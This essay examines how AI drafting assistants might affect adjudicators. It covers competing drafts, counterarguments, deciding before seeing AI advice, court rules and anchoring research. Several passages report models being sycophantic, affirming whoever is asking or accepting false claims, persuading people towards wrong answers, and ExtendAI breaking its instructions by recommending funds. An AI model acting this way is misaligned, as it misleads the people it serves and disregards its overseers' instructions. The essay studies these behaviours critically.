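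Drafting both outcomes might also double the reading. A fairly strong reply is that the drafts can share their account of the facts and the law and differ only on the disputed point. In the house-price experiment, both groups took about 18 minutes. Sekwenz and colleagues found that when the AI was right, the median time rose modestly, from 204 seconds to 236. But both experiments used short displays, and two full judgments would take more reading. Miller concedes that evaluative AI makes people do more mental work, which they tend to avoid.

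The order of the drafts may matter too. If an adjudicator first reads a draft that says 1,500, that figure could act as an anchor when she reaches the draft that says 600. The usual remedy is to randomise the order, which stops the tool from systematically favouring tenants or landlords but doesn't help a landlord whose draft happened to come second. Showing the two versions of each disputed paragraph side by side would probably help more, though she may still read the one on the left first. The model may also be affected by the order of the parties' briefs, which testers can check by swapping them.

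A more serious difficulty is that the drafts may differ in quality. A model that leans towards the tenant may write a better draft in her favour, and the adjudicator could mistake better writing for a better case. The experiments give mixed evidence on how much this matters. When Sekwenz and colleagues introduced an error by giving the wrong provision stronger arguments than its rivals, 74% of people still chose correctly. But in a follow-up to the house-price experiment, the evidence for one house pointed firmly to the wrong price, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose the wrong one. Supporters suggest having separate runs of the model write each draft from the same sources. That should make the drafts more even in quality, but it cannot correct a misreading that every run shares.

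Finally, competing drafts make it easy for an adjudicator to pick the result she already favoured. If she had to write the reasons herself, she might discover that they did not hold up, but competing drafts give her finished, well-phrased reasons whichever way she leans. Supporters answer that she could get the same ready-made reasons by asking any assistant to draft her preferred result, and that competing drafts at least show her the other side. A court could also require her to record why she rejected the other draft.

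The adjudicator may not read that other draft properly, however. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. An adjudicator with two drafts can do the same by using the one she dislikes to test the one she prefers, but receiving both does not make her do so.

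## The case for arguing against the leading view

An adjudicator who has read the deposit file will probably lean one way. Supporters of counterarguments say that another draft agreeing with her adds little, and that she needs the best case against her view. The trainee anaesthetists who made the best decisions looked for the case against their own views themselves. A busy adjudicator may not, so the assistant presents it to her.

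The assistant can argue against its own draft or against the adjudicator's tentative view. If it has drafted an order for the landlord to repay the tenant 1,500, it can add that the part covering the carpet is wrong if the tenant's apology was an admission. This shows the adjudicator where the draft is weakest. If the adjudicator is inclined to order 600 and let the landlord keep 900 for the carpet, the assistant can argue that the apology is too vague to prove that the tenant stained it. This tests the adjudicator's own reasoning, including mistakes that appear in no draft.

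An assistant that argues against its own draft may repeat any misreading of a document it made while drafting. It may also abandon a sound draft too readily, because models can be persuaded, although *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. An assistant that argues against the adjudicator's view has to disagree with its user, and sycophancy may weaken its objections.

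In *Beyond the Recommender*, Liu, Manson and colleagues (2026) propose a similar role for AI in management, where it would question a plan instead of recommending one. They expect managers to think harder about the information and find the work more tiring, but so far they have only proposed an experiment to test this.

### Thinking of reasons against a figure

The psychological case rests largely on "consider the opposite" experiments, which ask people why a figure or belief might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tried this on 60 car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter posing as a customer showed each of them a ten-year-old Opel. He told some that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 German marks, and others about 5,000. Half of the experts then gave their own estimate. The other half first heard that a friend of the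 customer thought the figure too low (or too high), and had to say what argued against the customer's figure.

| | Customer said 2,800 | Customer said 5,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate given at once | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Estimate after giving objections | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Giving objections reduced the influence of the customer's figure by about two-thirds, though the exact size of the reduction is uncertain because each group had only 15 experts. Other remedies had done worse. Mussweiler and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which neither a prize for accuracy nor an explicit warning reduced anchoring at all. Their explanation is that people test a suggested figure by recalling facts that fit it, and those facts still come to mind most easily when they make their own estimate. Asking for objections makes them think of other facts.

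The Opel experiment resembles arguing against the assistant's draft, because the figure people argued against came from someone else. A 1980 study by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff is a closer precedent for arguing against the adjudicator's own view. In that study, people who listed arguments against their own answers became less overconfident.

In both studies, though, people thought of the objections themselves. Reading a machine's objection takes less effort and may do less good.

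In a second experiment, Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students to estimate the chances of two political events after seeing a supposedly random figure of 20% or 80%. Some of the students first listed three arguments that the event would happen, and others listed three that it would not. The arguments moved the estimates in the direction they supported, but the random figure's effect stayed about the same. So an objection seems to offset an anchor rather than remove it, and it may offset too much or too little. If the 900 in a draft had no effect on the adjudicator, an objection to it could push her below the right amount for the carpet. Mussweiler and colleagues concede in a note that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment.

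### Appointed dissenters and sincere ones

Institutions have long appointed people to object. From 1587 the Catholic Church had a devil's advocate argue against each proposed saint, and kept the traditional office until 1983. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that such appointments work and describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

The first study used a task close to a judge's. Participants deliberated by computer, in what they believed were groups of four, on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case. All of them initially favoured less than $150,000. In some groups, one member argued for a much higher award. Participants understood either that this was her real opinion or that the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her messages came from a script, so the arguments were identical in both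 cases.

People who faced the sincere dissenter then listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position. In one condition of the second experiment, which used a management problem, the group knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing. People still produced no more solutions than usual, but they did produce more when a sincere dissenter used the same script.

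Other research points the same way but is less bleak. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real disagreement among members did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing course when they had both real disagreement and an appointed devil's advocate.

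An assistant told to attack whatever view the adjudicator holds is an appointed advocate. She knows it would have attacked the opposite view just as readily, so she learns nothing from the mere fact that it objects. A court could instead have the assistant analyse the case separately and object only when it reaches a different result. The objection would then be informative, but it would also be a recommendation, made after she has formed a view.

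None of these experiments used a machine. They measured thoughts, searches, solutions and investments, and none asked for a verdict that could be right or wrong. Nemeth suggests that role-play fails partly because nobody can persuade a role-player to change her position. It isn't clear whether people think about software that way.

In court, the parties themselves provide sincere dissent. When a California judge releases a tentative ruling, the side that is about to lose has a strong incentive to find the ruling's weakest point. An assistant's counterargument is therefore most useful when a party is absent, as in a default judgment, or has no lawyer. In a well-argued case, it may only repeat the losing side's brief.

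### When people read AI arguments for both answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether AI arguments help people to judge an AI's answers. The title refers to the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language called Lojban. The procedure ran as follows:

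1. Each person chose an answer alone and gave a probability that it was right.
2. Half of them, chosen at random, then read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer.
3. Everyone questioned a model about the problem. They knew that it was usually right but not always. Asked directly, it gave the correct answer to three of each person's four questions.
4. Each person gave a final answer and a new probability.

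People started at 55% correct, barely better than guessing. They finished at 73% if they had read the two arguments and 69% if they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's direct answers were 75% correct, so both groups would have done slightly better by copying them.

People who had read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong. Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy on the questions it got right. Supporters of counterarguments hope for this pattern, but it comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned, and wrong answers made up only a quarter of the total. The people who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, mainly because they trusted a usually correct model less.

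The second study gave people more time and a different kind of help. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw the model's answer to a question, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of things to check, written by the same model. The list did not help. People who had it scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Ten people who worked without AI also scored 73%.

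A court should worry more that people grew surer of the model's answer as they researched it, even when the answer was wrong and even when they could earn a bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that any support for part of the answer raised people's confidence in all of it. An adjudicator who checks a draft against the file and confirms the two invoices might likewise become more confident about what the apology meant, though the invoices have nothing to do with it.

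### Counterarguments that reverse a judgment

The first study by Recchia and colleagues showed people both sides, whereas Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, showed each person only the side they had rejected. They gave 130 people in Japan, aged 19 to 28 or 65 to 83, two moral dilemmas. In one, pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Each person rated the act from "definitely inappropriate" to "definitely appropriate". They then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument for the opposite view, read the argument aloud, and rated the act again.

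The argument moved 32% of people to the other side of the scale in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma. Neither trust in AI nor experience using it predicted who would reverse. People who found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse in both dilemmas, and in the switch dilemma so were people with low confidence. An adjudicator who distrusts AI may therefore be just as easily swayed by a fluent counterargument, and the effect would probably be greatest in the close cases where she wants help most.

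No one in the experiment answered twice without reading an argument, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. No one read a counterargument written by a human either, and that might have worked just as well. Because the dilemmas have no agreed answer, Tamura and colleagues cannot say whether people had learned something or had just given in. The result does show that one model could supply persuasive arguments in either direction. If two adjudicators took opposite views of the tenant's apology, the assistant could persuade each to adopt the other's view, which would swap their results.

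When a question has a right answer, researchers can measure how much truth helps an argument. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet chat with people taking a quiz and steer them towards an answer chosen in advance. People gave that answer 89% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong, partly because many would have answered correctly without help. Human persuaders, who were paid for succeeding, managed 85% and 35%, so the model's advantage over them was larger when it argued for wrong answers.

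Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that being right gave a model even less of an advantage. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with a model that argued for an assigned answer. Arguing for the right answer made the model more persuasive only when people were already very confident in their own answers. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to distrust a model that was always wrong, and it persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, it persuaded them 48% of the time. Adjudicators mostly work without such feedback, because an appeal may come years later or not at all.

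### When the risk outweighs the gain

A counterargument that can correct a wrong view can also overturn a right one. Suppose an issue has two possible answers, and the adjudicator's first view is right with probability p. Call the chance that a counterargument changes her mind c when she is wrong and h when she is right. It improves her accuracy only if

(1 − p) × c > p × h, or equivalently c / h > p / (1 − p).

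If an adjudicator is right 60% of the time, a counterargument improves her accuracy only if it is more than 1.5 times as likely to change her view when she is wrong as when she is right. At 80% the ratio has to exceed 4, and at 95% it has to exceed 19. Jones and colleagues found little difference between the effects of true and false arguments in most conditions, which would put the ratio near 1 and make counterarguments harmful for anyone who is right more than half the time. The first study by Recchia and colleagues is more encouraging. No one has measured the ratio for judges, who, unlike most people in these experiments, can check an objection against the file.

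Routine counterarguments therefore seem unwise in straightforward cases, where the adjudicator is nearly always right. They make more sense when she reports real doubt or when nobody has argued the other side. The harm a mistake would do also matters. Wrongly refusing asylum can send someone back to persecution, so a tribunal might reasonably want every refusal challenged, even if that led adjudicators to abandon some correct refusals. But challenging only refusals favours applicants, and lawmakers should make that choice openly rather than leave it to a software setting.

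c and h may have no clear meaning for questions of degree, such as how much of the 900 reflects ordinary wear. A change of mind on such a question is an improvement only if the adjudicator can name the fact or rule she had overlooked.

### What a good counterargument contains

A weak objection can do more harm than none. A draft that ends by noting that "another court might weigh the apology differently" looks tested, although that sentence would fit almost any case. The adjudicator easily dismisses the objection and may become surer of the draft, much as people became surer of their own views when they faced Nemeth's devil's advocate. According to an extract in Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, appointed dissenters in human groups gain little by pressing hard, so the exercise can become a formality.

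Against a tentative order to repay 600, a useful counterargument would contain at least the following:

- **The specific fact, and where to find it.** The tenant's message apologises for "the mess in the living room" and does not mention the carpet. She sent it at least a year before the landlord photographed the stain.
- **The authority.** The landlord must prove the damage, so the adjudicator cannot hold the missing inventory against the tenant merely because she has no proof of her own.
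- **What would have to be true for the argument to win.** It succeeds if the message could just as easily refer to something other than the carpet. It fails if earlier messages show that the landlord had complained about a stain.

The last item matters most because it gives her something to check, so she doesn't have to rely on which argument is more persuasive. She can look for the earlier messages or ask about them at the hearing. If she finds a complaint about a stain, she has better reason to keep her view.

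An objection should state the fact it relies on. The checklist in the second study by Recchia and colleagues only told people what to look into, and experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert to something useful. Any authority the objection cites also needs checking, because an invented case could overturn a correct decision. Matching every quotation to its source, as the Los Angeles default-judgment tool does, would help. If neither party has raised the point, the assistant should say so, because fairness will often require the adjudicator to let them answer it before she relies on it.

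Plain writing is probably safer than eloquence. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of people who saw only an AI's prediction outperformed the AI. The share was similar when the prediction came with a neutral explanation, but lower when the explanation was written to persuade. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, so an objection that opens by praising the adjudicator's careful reasoning deserves some suspicion.

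## The case for waiting until the adjudicator has decided

An adjudicator who reads a draft or an objection before making up her mind can't easily tell afterwards how much of the decision was her own. Supporters of waiting want the assistant to say nothing about the result until she has recorded her decision. In the deposit case, it may put the file in date order, add up the invoices and point out that the inventory is missing, but it doesn't propose a figure or interpret the apology.

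The adjudicator then writes something like "Repay 600. The apology admits the carpet stain, and the landlord has not proved the burn." The assistant helps with the text only after she has written this. Her two short reasons matter as much as the figure. If she records only "repay 600", the assistant has to find reasons for the full decision itself, and she will first read them in a draft that already supports her conclusion.

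The main argument for waiting is that an anchor is easier to prevent than to remove. In the Opel experiment, objections to the customer's figure removed only about two-thirds of its influence. An adjudicator who has seen no figure from the assistant has no such influence to correct for, though the parties' own figures in the file may still influence her. A recorded first answer also shows what she would have decided without advice, which the Los Angeles researchers could not tell about their students.

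In *Judging AI* (2025), a US federal judge describes asking a tool that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to analyse one free-speech claim from a Texas voting-rights trial, but only after his chambers had published their own findings. The trial had about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. Two or three of the 12 pages the tool produced were relevant. It applied the same legal test as he had, but he suspects this was because the side that favoured that test had filed more briefs. He was in a good position to notice this because he had already worked through the question. He suggests that judges could use such tools to question a finished draft.

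### What courts allow

Quebec's courts have adopted some of the strictest rules. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that the courts felt some urgency after a newspaper found references to non-existent cases in a Quebec decision. On 31 August 2026, the chief justices signed joint guidelines for judges at every level, from the municipal courts to the Court of Appeal.

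Under the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, judges should not use generative AI to reason about the law, analyse facts, weigh evidence, determine the outcome or write any of the analysis in a decision. They may use it to correct the language of their own texts, but not of draft judgments. This is stricter than having the assistant wait until the judge has decided, because a Quebec judge who had already written "repay 600" still could not use it even to correct the grammar of her reasons.

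Quebec's courts describe their guidelines on judges' use of generative AI as recommendations, although one clause flatly prohibits judges from using AI to determine an outcome or formulate reasons. The order of work appears only in an optional checklist, where judges ask themselves whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of that analysis. If not, they should not use the tool. In the press release about the guidelines, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec, 2026), the chief justices add that generative AI cannot do the judging "even in part".

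The guidelines allow AI to make descriptive selections, which report what someone said or wrote in a way that a reader can verify. They reserve normative selection, which means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible, for the judge. The two are hard to separate, since an AI that includes the tenant's apology in a summary but omits her message about the bins has already treated the apology as more relevant. For chronologies, the courts avoid this problem by having the judge pick out the facts first. But the judge then has to read the file closely before the tool can help, and many courts hope to reduce that reading.

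The rule on draft judgments may also be unpopular. The Superior Court of Québec's *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a 14-week trial with 22 volunteer judges that also excluded final drafting of judgments. The most common use was text revision, at 89%, followed by translation and writing support at 63% each. The pilot had no control group, so it shows what these judges found useful but not whether the tools affected their decisions.

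Other courts draw the line elsewhere. England and Wales set out their advice in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria* describes the rules in that Australian state. Pakistan has a chatbot for trial judges called JudgeGPT, which Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, helped to build and then tested. (It is separate from the article of that name by Ferrari and colleagues.)

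| Court system | Summaries | Legal research | Reasoning and drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | Descriptive only | Searches within specified documents | Not recommended |
| England and Wales | Useful, if the judge checks them | Not recommended, except as a reminder of familiar material | Legal analysis not recommended |
| Victoria | Allowed with approved tools | Allowed with approved tools | No use for decision-making |
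| Pakistan | Allowed | Allowed | Drafting allowed, but the judge must verify references |

England and Quebec give different reasons for similar advice. The English guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis because current public chatbots do not do it convincingly. That reason weakens as models improve, and they have improved a lot since October 2025. Quebec's chief justices object that judging is a human act, an objection that would apply even to a perfect model.

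The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued on 9 October 2026, brings England's approach closer to Quebec's. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement prohibits AI from determining outcomes or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the responsible judge must also review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. A judge could review, verify and approve a recommended ruling that she had read before forming any view. Whether the ruling displaced her reasoning would depend on how much reasoning she had done before reading it.

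A rule for judges can also fail to cover the people who write for them. The English guidance covers clerks and judicial assistants, but Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* found only three Canadian courts that said they had rules on how law clerks may use generative AI.

### The JudgeGPT trial

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales. JudgeGPT combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a search of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, and its answers link to the passages it found. Mehmood and colleagues randomly divided 1,559 judges from 118 district courts into three groups:

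- 1,197 received the tool and targeted training, which consisted of six 90-minute lectures on using it for judicial work and checking its answers.
- 180 received the tool and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 received only the general course.

Targeted training greatly increased use. Judges who received it sent about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those who took the general course.

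Court records count resolved cases by district, so the researchers could not compare the three groups directly. Instead, they looked at the share of each district's judges who had received the tool and targeted training in the first wave, in March 2024. The median district's share was about 20%, which corresponded to about 1,848 more resolved cases a year than having no such judges, an increase of 6.3% over the average.

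The increase is surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges accounted for all the extra cases, each of them resolved roughly 30% more. Judges in the trial had been deciding an average of 115 cases a month, so this would mean about eight more a week, while sending the tool about five prompts a week. The judges did not report working longer hours. The increase held up in several statistical checks, but another court should not count on one this large.

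More resolved cases could also mean more mistakes. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, but the fall was not significant after the strictest statistical corrections. The study counted only appeals within the trial courts, because reviews by higher courts can take years.

The researchers also used a GPT model to compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the training. The model rated the later opinion better about 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% for those without the tool. Its ratings matched the pooled view of two Pakistani lawyers 71% of the time, and the lawyers agreed with each other 73% of the time. This is useful evidence about the opinions' writing and reasoning, but a well-written opinion can still reach the wrong result.

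In the chat logs, nearly 60% of prompts asked for information. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already decided the result or the content and wanted help producing or editing the text. In another fifth, judges left more of the substance to the AI, for example by asking what the right decision was or requesting an opinion with little input. Targeted training increased editing and summarising and reduced open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. Mehmood and colleagues also describe this as a move away from generating full texts, but the decrease they report is in open-ended questions.

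The results are consistent with the case for having judges decide before they ask the tool about the outcome. The researchers steered judges towards using the tool for limited support tasks, and courts with more of those judges resolved more cases without a visible rise in appeals. But the study did not test whether deciding first helps, because every judge with the tool could ask about the outcome at any time. A test would give two groups of judges the same tool and training, and require only one group to record a decision before asking about the outcome.

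### Answering before seeing advice

In an experiment outside the courts, described in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. These obstacles, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance on the AI but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy thinking hard.

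Answering first can also make people too attached to their answers. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. An adjudicator who has written "repay 600" may likewise defend that figure against a sound correction.

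Advice that comes after a decision can still make people re-examine the evidence. The Norwegian clinicians had already chosen a treatment when they saw the 76% risk score, and the specialist went back to the video anyway. But she was responding to a score that contradicted her, which an assistant that only polishes text would not have given her.

### Commenting on the adjudicator's own reasons

An assistant can also respond to the reasons behind a first answer. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to manage a simulated portfolio of investment funds. Everyone used two assistants in random order. RecommendAI suggested funds to add or remove. With ExtendAI, people first wrote down what they planned to trade and why, and the assistant returned their text with its comments inserted in bold. The researchers told ExtendAI to point out blind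 spots without recommending particular funds.

With ExtendAI, 23% of people's trades departed from their written plan, while 45% of trades with RecommendAI came from its suggestions. These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to compare how much the two tools influenced people. People using ExtendAI took about twice as long, 17 minutes instead of nine, and spent about eight of those minutes writing the plan. They also looked at more of the 31 available funds, an average of 20 instead of 13.

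The participants' opinions were mixed. After deciding, 67% felt confident with ExtendAI and 86% with RecommendAI, but once they saw how their portfolios had performed, more were satisfied with the decisions they had made using ExtendAI. Fewer said ExtendAI had given them new insights. The portfolios became slightly better spread across countries with ExtendAI and across sectors with RecommendAI. These differences are only suggestive, because there were 21 participants and no statistical tests. The participants were also choosing investments for an invented client, with no single right answer.

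In the deposit case, an assistant of this kind might add a comment after the adjudicator's sentence about the apology, noting that the message does not mention the carpet. Because the comment appears next to the step it questions, she doesn't have to compare her reasoning with a separate argument. However, in early tests, ExtendAI occasionally recommended specific funds despite its instructions. A court assistant instructed not to comment on the outcome could similarly do so anyway.

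### When the assistant knows the result

An adjudicator who decides before consulting the assistant avoids seeing its view first, but her prompt then reveals her conclusion to the assistant. Schlegel, writing as a judge in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, warns that if a prompt signals a conclusion, the tool tends to build an argument around it. This may help an advocate, but it can strengthen a judge's confirmation bias. He worries most about judges who turn to AI before they have studied the record and heard the arguments. Yet a judge who has done both still signals her conclusion clearly when she asks for reasons to support "repay 600".

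Training can make a model sycophantic, because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. A sycophantic model may abandon a correct answer when the user objects, accept a false premise, or leave out whatever does not suit the user. Omissions are the hardest of these to notice in a draft decision.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presented models with moral conflicts described from either side's point of view. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong. An assistant that behaved like this could tell one adjudicator that the apology was a clear admission and another that it was too vague to prove anything.

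*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev) altered competition problems to make the statements false, then asked models to prove them. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best, but still accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and the newer ones may do better, especially at mathematics.

The legal evidence is more limited. In Ho and Martin's test, a model accepted an invented holding, a false statement about the law that a judge could look up. A debatable result is harder to check. If the file could support either reading of the apology, an assistant that argues for the adjudicator's reading makes no error that a citation check would find. But she loses the chance to discover, by writing the reasons herself, that her reading is hard to justify.

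### Reasons that will not write

Judges sometimes say that an opinion "will not write", meaning that they chose a result and then could not find honest reasons for it. One reply to the sycophancy objection is to require the assistant to report when this happens. It would draft reasons for the recorded result, but tell the adjudicator when the file or the law did not support them.

The duty could work well for gaps that the assistant can find by checking. Suppose the adjudicator lets the landlord keep 900 for the carpet, but the invoice is for only 700. Her reasons will not support that figure, and the assistant can show her why. If she has held the missing inventory against the tenant, it can also point out that the landlord has to prove the damage.

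Questions of weight are harder. A judge may struggle with a paragraph because she does not believe what she is writing. A language model can write fluently that the apology was an admission, or that it was not, so it may meet no difficulty that it could report. The *BrokenMath* result is discouraging because the best model went along with false theorems more than a quarter of the time, even though they have no valid proof. A false theorem is the clearest example of a conclusion that cannot be justified in writing, and no comparable test exists for a paragraph about an apology.

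The assistant's silence could also reassure adjudicators too much. Suppose that 10 of 100 recorded results are untenable, and that the assistant objects to seven of them and to nine of the 90 sound ones. Nine of its 16 objections are then mistaken, and the adjudicators may start to ignore them all. The other three untenable decisions go out with polished reasons and no warning. The adjudicators may be surer of them than if they had written the reasons themselves, because the assistant had a duty to object and did not.

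A narrower duty would be more reliable. The assistant could write up only the reasons the adjudicator has recorded, put the supporting passage beside each one, and leave a visible gap where it finds no support. In the deposit case, the draft would quote "the mess in the living room" and leave a gap where there should be support for linking the mess to the carpet stain. The adjudicator would then have to fill the gap or reconsider the 900. Better training might also make the assistant less sycophantic, but leaving a gap does not depend on its willingness to disagree with her.

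The court could also ask the same question about the apology in a separate run of the model that isn't given the adjudicator's result. If the two runs interpret the message differently, her result may have influenced the first. The second interpretation is a recommendation on the disputed point, but she sees it only after recording her own interpretation.

This takes time, because the adjudicator has to reach a result unaided, note her reasons and then fill the gaps in the draft. That seems reasonable for a contested hearing, but a Los Angeles research attorney with four minutes for a default file may not have time to form a first answer worth recording. She would also get the recommendations and citations that made students more accurate only after she had done the searching herself.

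## How far judges follow what they are given

Making the adjudicator wait for a draft delays her, which is worthwhile only if seeing the draft first would have made her decision worse. A court can pick whichever form of draft is quickest if adjudicators discount poor advice unaided. But if a draft sways them towards its result even when it is wrong, the choice between one draft, two drafts and none affects who wins.

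The research seems to conflict. Psychologists have found that irrelevant numbers change the damages judges award and the sentences they give, sometimes by a lot, but researchers studying real courts have found that computer-generated risk scores change judges' decisions very little.

### Numbers that should not matter

The best-known experiments appeared in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack. Englich (2006) describes two of them in *Blind or Biased?*. In the first, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The researchers told them that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. Each participant said whether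 the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. Those who saw the nine-month demand gave longer sentences than those who saw the three-month demand.

Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so in the second experiment participants produced it themselves by throwing dice. The researchers had loaded the dice to give the same two demands. These participants were junior lawyers with some courtroom experience, not judges. Of them, 79% said the number was irrelevant to their sentence, but those who threw the higher number still gave longer sentences.

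*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a related experiment in which experienced trial judges heard a sentencing demand from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Judges who heard a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who heard 12, which is a little over a third of the 22-month gap between the demands. Across this series of studies, Englich found that experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and felt much more certain of their sentences.

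American judges show the same weakness. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges for several kinds of error. In the anchoring test, the judges only had to set damages for a claimant badly injured by a delivery truck. Some first ruled on a frivolous motion to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Nearly all of them rejected the motion. They then awarded an average of $882,000, while judges who had not seen the motion awarded an average of $1,249,000. According to the legal news site Above the Law, 50 judges saw the motion and 66 did not.

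Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, summarise the experiments that followed:

| Who decided | Figure they saw | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Judges told to ignore settlement talks | Claimant's demand of $175,000, or of $10 million | Lower awards after the low demand, higher after the high one |
| Bankruptcy judges | Original loan rate of 21%, legally irrelevant | Higher interest rates |
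| Administrative law judges | $415,300 awarded on a television court show | Median award of $50,000 instead of $6,250 |

Asking the administrative law judges to explain their awards did not reduce the effect. This suggests that writing reasons may not correct a figure, though a full judgment requires more careful reasoning than a short explanation in a survey. In another test, judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months rather than years, so the unit specified in a drafting template can also influence the result.

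Rachlinski and colleagues admit that most of these figures could have seemed informative. A judge might reasonably think that a claimant who demands $10 million has a serious injury. The dice were plainly uninformative, but the researchers wonder whether participants took such an odd procedure seriously. The first doubt matters less for a drafting assistant, because a draft's figure is supposed to be informative. An adjudicator has more reason to move towards that figure than towards a number from a television show, but she may also do so when the figure is wrong.

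*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. It measured the anchoring effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Among legal professionals, d was 0.49 when one group saw an anchor and the other saw none, and 0.84 when one group saw a high anchor and the other a low one. For lay people the figures were 0.64 and 0.94, but the difference from professionals could be due to chance. The published studies probably exaggerate the effect, because experiments that find nothing are less likely to be published. Correcting for this cut the overall d from 0.58 to 0.40 for an anchor versus none, and from 0.91 to 0.62 for a high anchor versus a low one, effects that would still matter to a litigant.

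Some evidence also comes from real sentencing. In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011) studied cases in which people had miscalculated the advisory sentence. Such a mistake has nothing to do with the crime, so if the sentence changes with it, the judge has probably followed the wrong number. Rachlinski and colleagues report that these errors, on forms from Maryland, influenced sentences. This is probably the closest real-court parallel to a flawed draft.

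Mark Bennett, a federal judge in Iowa who has sentenced more than 4,000 people, suspects the federal sentencing guidelines work the same way. The US Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, but sentences stayed about as long as before. Anchoring could explain this, but judges may also have agreed with the guidelines or found it safer to stay near them.

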